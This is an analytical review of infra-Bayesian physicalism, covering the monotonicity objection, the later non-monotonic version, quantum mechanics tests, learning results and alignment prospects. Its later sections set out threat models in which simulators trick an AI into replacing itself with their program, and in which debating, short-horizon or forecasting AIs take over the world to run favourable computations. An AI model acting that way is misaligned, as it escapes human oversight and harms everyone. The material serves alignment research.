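| Hidden copies the agent assumes | Badness of one more torture | Value of one more ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| None of either | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| A trillion of each | 0.5 | 0.0000005 |
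| A trillion tortures, no ice creams | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last row, the agent chooses the torture. The middle row is a reply to the obvious defence that any theory has problems in a universe big enough to contain copies of everything. Matolcsi admitted to being confused about such universes. But a Bayesian has no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream, so both values shrink together, torture remains a million times worse, and only the agent that assumes the worst prefers it.

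One could avoid the objection by making badness proportional to the number of copies, so that the extra victim would always count for a million. Matolcsi pointed out that IBP would then need reworking, because it relies on identical copies not counting separately. He thought that needing such a fix would still reveal a serious weakness in infra-Bayesianism.

A reader also worried that discounting copies might lead an agent to fill the universe with the best possible lives, then with slightly less good ones, and so on down. Matolcsi preferred this to endless copies of a single ideal life, and thought that a large enough penalty for suffering would probably stop the agent before it reached lives that were bad overall. An agent that obeys the monotonicity principle can't have such a penalty, so it would have no reason to stop before reaching those lives.

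Kosoy replied that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. IBP makes this assumption because the assumption gives hypotheses natural mathematical properties when their descriptions become finer. She conjectures that these properties are important for learning, but doesn't know whether they are necessary. She also stressed that she was suggesting directions for research, not calling for anyone to build an AI on these assumptions now.

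Her reply correctly narrows Matolcsi's claim. An infra-Bayesian agent would refuse the trade if its hypotheses put a limit on hidden torture, or if its loss depended only on what it observes. Ordinary experience also limits what the agent has to fear. As Matolcsi told another commenter, the agent soon learns that the chair in the room isn't broken, so some law must be restraining Murphy.

But experience can't help with things the agent will never observe, so any limit on the torture inside quarks would have to come from the agent's prior. A major appeal of infra-Bayesianism is that a hypothesis can leave part of the world completely open. That is harmless for the odd-numbered bits in Kosoy's example, as long as the agent doesn't care about them. If the agent does care about the part left open, it has to assume the worst. Matolcsi's argument therefore applies to any infra-Bayesian agent that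 cares about unobserved suffering, discounts copies, and has no built-in reason to think hidden suffering is rare. IBP was designed for agents that care about things they don't observe, so this is not an unusual case for it.

Another commenter proposed changing what counts as the worst case. The commenter argued that pessimism usually makes sense, because random changes to a human body or a city nearly always make it worse, but that some situations are worse than random. A student who deliberately gives wrong answers on a five-option multiple-choice test scores 0%, and random guessing would raise that to 20%. Meteorites falling on a minefield would improve it by setting off some of the mines. Almost any sabotage would improve a world built to maximize suffering.

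The commenter therefore suggested assigning a value of zero to the state an environment reaches when thoroughly randomized, and having Murphy push everything towards zero. The agent would no longer assume that unseen places are full of torture, and it would expect Murphy's help against anyone trying to create a hell. The commenter didn't know how the change would affect the theory's proofs.

The commenter's proposed rule would certainly remove the main guarantee of infra-Bayesianism. Suppose an agent's hypothesis allows environments with expected utilities of −10, 0 and 5. Ordinary infra-Bayesianism uses −10, so the agent can be sure of doing at least that well if the hypothesis is true. The proposed rule uses 0, so an agent in the first environment would do worse than it had calculated. The rule might still give more sensible decisions, but it would need a new justification.

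### Versions without the principle

Kosoy later found a way to remove the principle from IBP. In the original theory, a belief about which programs are running was acceptable only if the bridge transform left it unchanged, and every such belief allows for extra programs. She replaced this with a weaker condition, which she summarized as two requirements. If the output of program P determines whether program Q runs, then P must be running too. If two programs are logically equivalent, either both run or neither does. A belief can meet both requirements and still rule out a program.

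Kosoy defined the "conservative bridge transform" to get such beliefs from a description of physics. It starts with the original transform, keeps only the possibilities in which the physical world determines as little as it can about the outputs of programs, and then adds whatever is needed to satisfy the new condition. Kosoy informally interpreted this to mean that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

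In the lamp example, the original transform allows any probability from 60% to 100% that the program is running, while the conservative transform gives exactly 60%. If the agent's loss is 9 when the program runs and 5 when it doesn't, as before, its expected loss under the conservative transform is 7.4. Rewiring the lamp so that its colour no longer depended on the program would reduce that loss to 5. Under the original theory, the loss would be 9 with or without the change, so the agent would have no reason to rewire the lamp.

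Marcus Ogren published the full definitions and proofs on 2 April 2025 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, and credited Kosoy with all the mathematics. The paper shows that the conservative transform can produce every belief that satisfies the new condition, including beliefs that certain programs aren't running. It also shows that blending or intersecting acceptable beliefs gives an acceptable belief, which Ogren takes as weak evidence that the concept is natural. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off copy. Ogren considers the monotonicity problem "resolved" and much of the original post obsolete.

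The conservative transform is close to the "cheap way" out that Kosoy and Appel rejected in 2021, and it has the drawback they predicted. A footnote in Ogren's post gives an example with one physical state and one program, which outputs either 1 or 2. An agent with no idea which output is correct concludes that the program is definitely not running, because nothing physical depends on it. If the agent then narrows its belief to "the output is 1", it concludes that the program is definitely running, because it can't be certain of an output that nothing has computed. Under the original transform, the first belief would have left open whether the program was running.

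The second conclusion is reasonable, but the first should not have excluded it. In a theory based on worst cases, ruling out possibilities should never make the worst case worse. Here, an agent that dislikes the program would calculate a loss of 5 and then, after ruling out one output, a loss of 9. A more detailed description can have the same effect. If a closer look at the lamp revealed a flicker that always depended on the program's output, the probability that the program was running would rise from exactly 60% to 100% and the loss from 7.4 to 9, so the earlier figure was never a true upper limit.

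Nobody has shown how much this matters for learning. An IBP agent makes progress by looking for finer descriptions of its world, and in the original theory these could only lower the loss it calculated. Without that property, it may be harder to prove a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the agent does than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. The original theory had no regret bounds either, and Ogren calls the missing learning theory the biggest gap in IBP.

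Ogren sees it as an advantage of IBP that an agent able to dislike computations would avoid "mindcrime", which means harming people by simulating them in too much detail. Under the original principle, the agent would have had no reason to avoid it. But Ogren also warns that a fear of mindcrime could interfere with learning, because the agent might refuse to run calculations it needs. One suggested remedy is to make the agent unconcerned about mindcrime on a single trusted computer. This would make it willing to experiment again, but would also allow some of the harm that the new version had let it avoid.

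The new version answers the original objection, since an agent can now regard a life as worse than nothing and act to prevent it. It also blocks Matolcsi's trade within IBP, because the agent no longer assumes that quarks are full of torture, though it still can't find out that they aren't. Kosoy thinks the old principle was right about learning in a way that still holds in the new framework: an agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one isn't. Under the conservative transform, the agent therefore assumes that programs aren't running unless there is a reason to think they are. Most people assume the same about suffering inside quarks, but that is a judgement about what is plausible and doesn't follow from worst-case reasoning alone.

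## Whether it makes progress on AI alignment

Removing the monotonicity principle answered an objection to IBP but did not show that the theory is useful for alignment. Kosoy's main argument that it is useful concerns malign priors, which she brought up at the end of her interview with Filan, when he asked whether he had missed anything.

### Malign priors

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano first described the problem. Kosoy admitted that it sounds absurd but said she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. The problem arises because a Cartesian agent's bridge rule makes the ordinary hypothesis about the world very long, and each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's weight.

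Suppose a different universe with simple laws contains beings who want to control ours. They work out that we are building a powerful AI, and they simulate it receiving the observations it would receive here. They record those observations somewhere that is easy to describe in their own physics, such as in their equivalent of electron spins. The AI can then explain its observations as the data recorded there. This hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, but a much shorter one.

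If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, it starts with 2^100 (about a million trillion trillion) times as much weight. Evidence doesn't reduce this advantage as long as the simulators copy our world faithfully, because both hypotheses then predict the same observations. The AI therefore becomes practically certain that it is in the simulation.

The simulators now control what the AI expects to happen next. A false prediction would expose them, so they save it for a moment when exposure no longer matters. They might have the AI predict that something wonderful will happen if it replaces itself with a program they designed, and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself, nothing wonderful happens, and the new program works for the simulators. Filan mentioned a variant in which they threaten disaster if the AI ever disobeys them. The AI never does, so it never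 learns that the threat was empty. Kosoy added that an AI restricted to making forecasts would also be vulnerable, because people might act irreversibly on a forecast.

An IBP agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, so ordinary physics is no longer penalised for needing a long bridge rule, and simulators gain nothing by writing the observations in a convenient place. Kosoy conjectured a more general result, a version of Aumann's agreement theorem. That theorem says that two Bayesians with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each one's prior is written from its own point of view, so an AI can conclude that it is in a simulation when a person with the same evidence would not. Kosoy expected IBP agents in the same universe to agree, but had not proved it.

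David Matolcsi, who reviewed infra-Bayesianism in February 2023 after studying it with Kosoy for three months, counted resistance to this attack in IBP's favour. He also warned that hardly anyone had looked for similar tricks that would work on IBP agents. They reason readily about beings they can never interact with, and he worried that this could lead them to make concessions to beings that don't exist. He doubted that the original attack would ever happen, because he didn't expect anyone to build an AI close enough to the idealised reasoner it targets. Christiano doesn't expect that either. The argument is therefore stronger evidence that the standard theory of ideal reasoning is flawed than that any planned system is dangerous.

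Kosoy also conceded that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism for themselves, as one hypothesis among many. AIXI could not, because a physicalist hypothesis has to include the agent's own source code, and AIXI is uncomputable, so its code would be infinitely long. But an agent with a computer to experiment on might find that the computer can run a short version of its code. Kosoy thought this would reduce the problem, although an agent that began as a physicalist would still have some advantages. She added that even if nobody has to build physicalism in, researchers need to understand it to predict what such an agent will come to believe. This defence is reasonable, but it makes IBP more a tool for analysing AI systems than a design for them.

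### Stating goals that a person and an AI can share

An AI may not describe the world in human terms, which makes it hard to say what an honest answer from it would be. Abram Demski had discussed this difficulty shortly before the interview, in connection with getting an AI to report everything it knows, and had mentioned computationalism as a possible solution. Kosoy told Filan that IBP makes that solution precise, because two agents can both refer to which programs are running and what those programs output, whatever concepts they use.

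The same idea could keep an AI's goals stable while it learns. Matolcsi imagined an AI that sees the world as made up of people, trees and stones, and wants good things to happen to the people. It then reads a chemistry textbook and learns that there are only atoms. Its goal might lose its meaning, or the AI might translate it badly and start maximizing diamonds, because they were the only valuable things it could define in terms of atoms. An IBP agent's goals are about computations from the start, so a better theory of matter doesn't force it to translate them.

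Matolcsi didn't expect a real AI to break down in this way, but he thought it a good sign that a theory built for a different problem had produced an answer. He was less comfortable with the answer itself, which implies that an AI could simulate the moments of someone's life a thousand years apart, or out of order, without losing anything of value. He also thought most people would reject the idea that everything valuable is a computation, and he was reluctant to build it into a powerful AI over their objections.

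In Kosoy's alignment proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI would search its model of the universe for the agents whose choices brought it into existence, decide which of them are its users, infer what they want, and help them get it. The proposal relies on IBP for a test of which programs are running and a measure of how intelligently a program pursues a given goal.

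One difficulty is that people may not be the kind of agent IBP describes. Kosoy has suggested a variant in which the AI gives its user a privileged place in the universe. The user's goals can then depend on the user's own actions and observations, and don't have to obey the monotonicity principle. But the AI again needs a bridge rule, this time for the user, so it could come to believe in a simulation. Kosoy argues that this would not be an alignment failure, because the user would have just as much reason to believe it.

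Matolcsi objected to the aim of PreDCA more than to its details. He didn't want any AI to work out people's values and then maximize them, because it might discover something about the universe that nobody had prepared for. For example, it might conclude that brains will form by chance long after the stars have died, and that their welfare matters enormously. He would want the AI to tell people and wait rather than reorganise the Earth around it. Kosoy replied that she hopes to understand such questions far better before anyone builds the AI, and that working out the mathematics is usually the better way to understand them.

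### Quantum mechanics as a test

Physicists have argued for about a century over what quantum mechanics implies about reality. Kosoy attributes their confusion to the lack of a rigorous theory of how an agent should think about the world it is in. If IBP is such a theory, it should clear up the confusion.

In 2022 Kosoy had a sketch of how infra-Bayesian physicalism would handle quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics uses a formula called the Born rule to give the probabilities for any single measurement, but it doesn't give joint probabilities for measurements that can't be made together. Kosoy's hypothesis applies the Born rule to each measurement separately and leaves the correlations between them completely open. She expected the bridge transform to recover all the usual predictions. She told Filan that, outside some very strange experiments, there would be only one branch of reality and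 one copy of everything.

A researcher who posts as Yegreg worked out the details with Kosoy's help. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Yegreg, 2024) models an agent as a policy and a memory tape of its observations. The results supported only part of Kosoy's sketch. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the textbook account, an agent that measures a fair quantum coin sees either heads or tails, so there is a 50% chance that no copy of it sees heads. In Yegreg's smallest example, IBP puts that chance at no more than about 13%, and the same is true of tails, so there are usually two copies of the agent, one for each result.

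The two accounts agree about extreme cases. If an event has a textbook probability of p, the highest probability IBP allows for no copy observing it is between 1 − √(p(2 − p)) and 1 − p. For a one-in-a-million event, this upper limit is more than 99.8%. A long run of measurements that broke the Born rule would be at least as unlikely as such an event, so the copies that exist will almost certainly find that quantum mechanics holds. Yegreg also proved that the best achievable losses under the two accounts converge over time if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

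IBP gives a clearer answer than textbook quantum mechanics in the Wigner's friend puzzle. The friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend assumes that her measurement had a single definite outcome, she expects Wigner to get either of two results with equal probability. Wigner, who treats the laboratory as one quantum system, is certain which result he will get. IBP gives the same prediction as Wigner, and a friend who follows IBP acts on that prediction.

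Kosoy later called this a milestone and said she hadn't been sure beforehand that it would work. It was a real test, since it could have failed and it overturned her expectation of a single branch. But the model assumes the Born rule and divides the universe into an agent and an environment by hand, a boundary IBP was meant to remove. Kosoy's original reasoning also used the monotonicity principle, and she notes that the result still needs rechecking for the version without it. The test supports IBP as a theory of how agents fit into physics, but it provides no direct evidence that IBP would help make an AI safe.

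### What has been proved about learning

Kosoy and Appel proved no loss bounds in their original post and marked its definition of counterfactuals as tentative. Kosoy told Filan that the ideas should yield at least some very simple bounds. For example, if the agent can find out which universe it is in by running an experiment, without losing anything by doing so, it should do as well as if it had known from the start.

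Real experiments can be fatal, which is a problem for every theory of learning. Suppose that in one possible world the agent's first move decides whether it goes to heaven or hell, and that in another the same moves have the opposite effects. No policy does well in both. Because of such traps, Kosoy has since proposed that an IBP agent should only have to learn mathematical facts, by running calculations before anyone deploys it. Her definition ignores the side effects of those calculations, including any harm to people they simulate. It states what a successful agent would achieve, but she has not yet shown that such an agent exists.

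More is known about infra-Bayesianism in general. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi (2023) compared its guarantees with those of classical learning theory. One example is a sequence of two symbols, with one symbol at every position divisible by a square number larger than 1 and the other everywhere else. Every fourth position therefore has the same symbol.

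Suppose an ordinary learner considers only sequences that a machine with finitely many states could generate. All of its hypotheses make this sequence extremely improbable. The learner could guess every symbol wrong and still meet the usual standard, because that standard measures performance only on the hypotheses the learner considers.

An infra-Bayesian learner can have the hypothesis that every fourth symbol is fixed and the others could be anything. To meet the corresponding standard, it must in the long run get at least a quarter of the symbols right, but not necessarily the fixed ones. In *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi said he was only moderately satisfied with this, and Kosoy replied that what matters is how well the agent does overall. Matolcsi judged the guarantees "pretty weak" but better than the classical ones. However, in 2011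 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that a classical Bayesian who considers every computable sequence will learn that the even bits are fixed, even if the odd ones follow no computable pattern. Infra-Bayesianism is more useful for agents that can't consider so many hypotheses.

Matolcsi also described an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough good things happen that none of its hypotheses can explain, the guarantee lapses, and the theory no longer rules out that the agent will touch the stove again. Kosoy answered that a natural learning algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis gave it a reason to. She proposed a stricter standard to rule this out, then found that the standard made no sense as stated. She tentatively concluded that such an agent may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never be sure that doing so has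 no hidden benefit.

In April 2023 Matolcsi wrote that IBP had produced no actual results. Kosoy called this unfair, since the original post contains theorems, but agreed that there were no major results. Matolcsi then distinguished results about a theory's own concepts from answers to questions that people were already asking. Complex analysis, for instance, became important partly because it helped to prove theorems about prime numbers. Kosoy thought the line was blurry, because a theory of intelligent agents is itself the goal and early theorems may be necessary steps towards it. The work on quantum mechanics is IBP's best candidate so far for a result that meets Matolcsi's standard, although the question it answers comes from physics.

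### Safety methods that IBP would undermine

Kosoy herself concluded that IBP makes most alignment methods less safe, which is one of the most damaging arguments against using it in practice. She gave three examples.

In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and each wins only if the other loses. If one debater's loss is L, the other's is −L. Under the monotonicity principle, running an extra program can't raise L or −L, so it can't change L at all. L is therefore constant, and the debaters have nothing to compete over. Kosoy suggested that they would instead cooperate to take over the world and then run each debater's code with the input "I won the debate".

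Another method is to make an AI care mainly about the near future, so that it has no use for long, dangerous plans. But an IBP agent doesn't care when a program runs. It would instead care about its code running on short histories, and it could take over the world first and run those histories afterwards. Similarly, an AI rewarded for accurate forecasts could take over the world and then run itself with inputs that show its forecasts coming true.

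The proof about debate doesn't apply to the version of IBP without the monotonicity principle, because a loss function can now penalize running a program. Dropping the principle doesn't obviously help with the other two examples, which depend on the agent valuing computations no matter when or where they run.

Kosoy concluded that using IBP to defend against malign priors is counterproductive unless the AI also learns what people value, as in PreDCA. She added that if malign priors are a serious threat, methods that don't involve learning people's values may be doomed. IBP's main benefit for alignment therefore depends on value learning, one of the most ambitious approaches to the problem.

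### Distance from real AI systems

Most of Matolcsi's doubts were about Kosoy's research agenda as a whole. The agenda's premise is that a capable AI will resemble some ideal agent that is easier to understand. For example, nobody can read Garry Kasparov's brain, but one can prove that a perfect chess player never falls for a simple four-move checkmate, and safely predict that Kasparov won't either.

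Matolcsi didn't think this would work for the first dangerous AIs. He compared them to Napoleon, who had goals and sometimes changed his mind, but whose opponents would have gained nothing from a better theory of ideal decision-making. He expected such AIs to rely on a messy set of rules of thumb, as people do, and he thought they would arrive before anyone had a training method based on principles they understood. He advised newcomers to try the problems on their own before studying infra-Bayesianism. He was more critical of IBP, which he called a failed framework because of the monotonicity principle, but Kosoy has since found a way to remove that principle.

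Demski finds infra-Bayesianism very promising but doubted that anyone could complete a theory of agents soon, so even a correct theory could arrive too late. Kosoy has been more hopeful, at least about a theory of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. She once predicted that there would probably be a pretty good one within a decade.

The computing power an infra-Bayesian agent needs depends on its prior. Kosoy told Filan that a prior over all computable hypotheses makes the agent uncomputable, as it does for AIXI. Limiting the size and running time of the hypotheses makes the agent computable, but it still needs an extremely large amount of computation, and only very simple priors need little. Nobody has yet described a prior that is both rich and practical, but Kosoy believes one is possible because deep learning does well in many different fields with simple algorithms.

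She defends the work's distance from practice as part of her method. She starts with the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something non-trivial to prove, proves it, and then removes the assumptions one at a time. Much of mathematics develops this way, and the approach makes the lack of applications after a few years unsurprising. But it also means outsiders have little to judge the work by until most of the assumptions are gone.

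### The work in 2025 and 2026

Kosoy now calls IBP "Formal Computational Realism", which she thinks is closer to the terms philosophers use. She also thinks one can even see the theory as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computations. A later version of LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index, which runs to December 2025, lists only one 2025 post specifically about IBP, Marcus Ogren's account of the version without the monotonicity principle.

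Work on infra-Bayesianism in general has moved faster. *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* announced a paper in April 2025, with Appel as first author, that extends the most general known theory of regret bounds to infra-Bayesian agents, although its bounds are slightly looser than the originals. The paper also connects infra-Bayesianism with Garrabrant induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Brittany Gelb's introductory series continued until December 2025, and papers from 2026 examine how much computation robust bandit problems need and how infra-Bayesian agents compare with standard ones. None of this work provides the regret bounds that IBP lacks.

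Kosoy has also been trying to bring in more people. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, the page where she posts brief notes, links to a February 2025 post gauging interest in a mentorship programme for her agenda, and to a January 2026 call for applicants through the research organisation PIBBSS.

There is still little outside criticism. *Against Infrabayesianism*, posted by a user called tailcalled in July 2025, received a score of −15. One commenter questioned the assumption that the unknown parts of the world are hostile, arguing that people find it easier to cooperate for good purposes than for bad ones. This objection is to infra-Bayesianism's worst-case rule and would apply equally to agents that have nothing to do with IBP.
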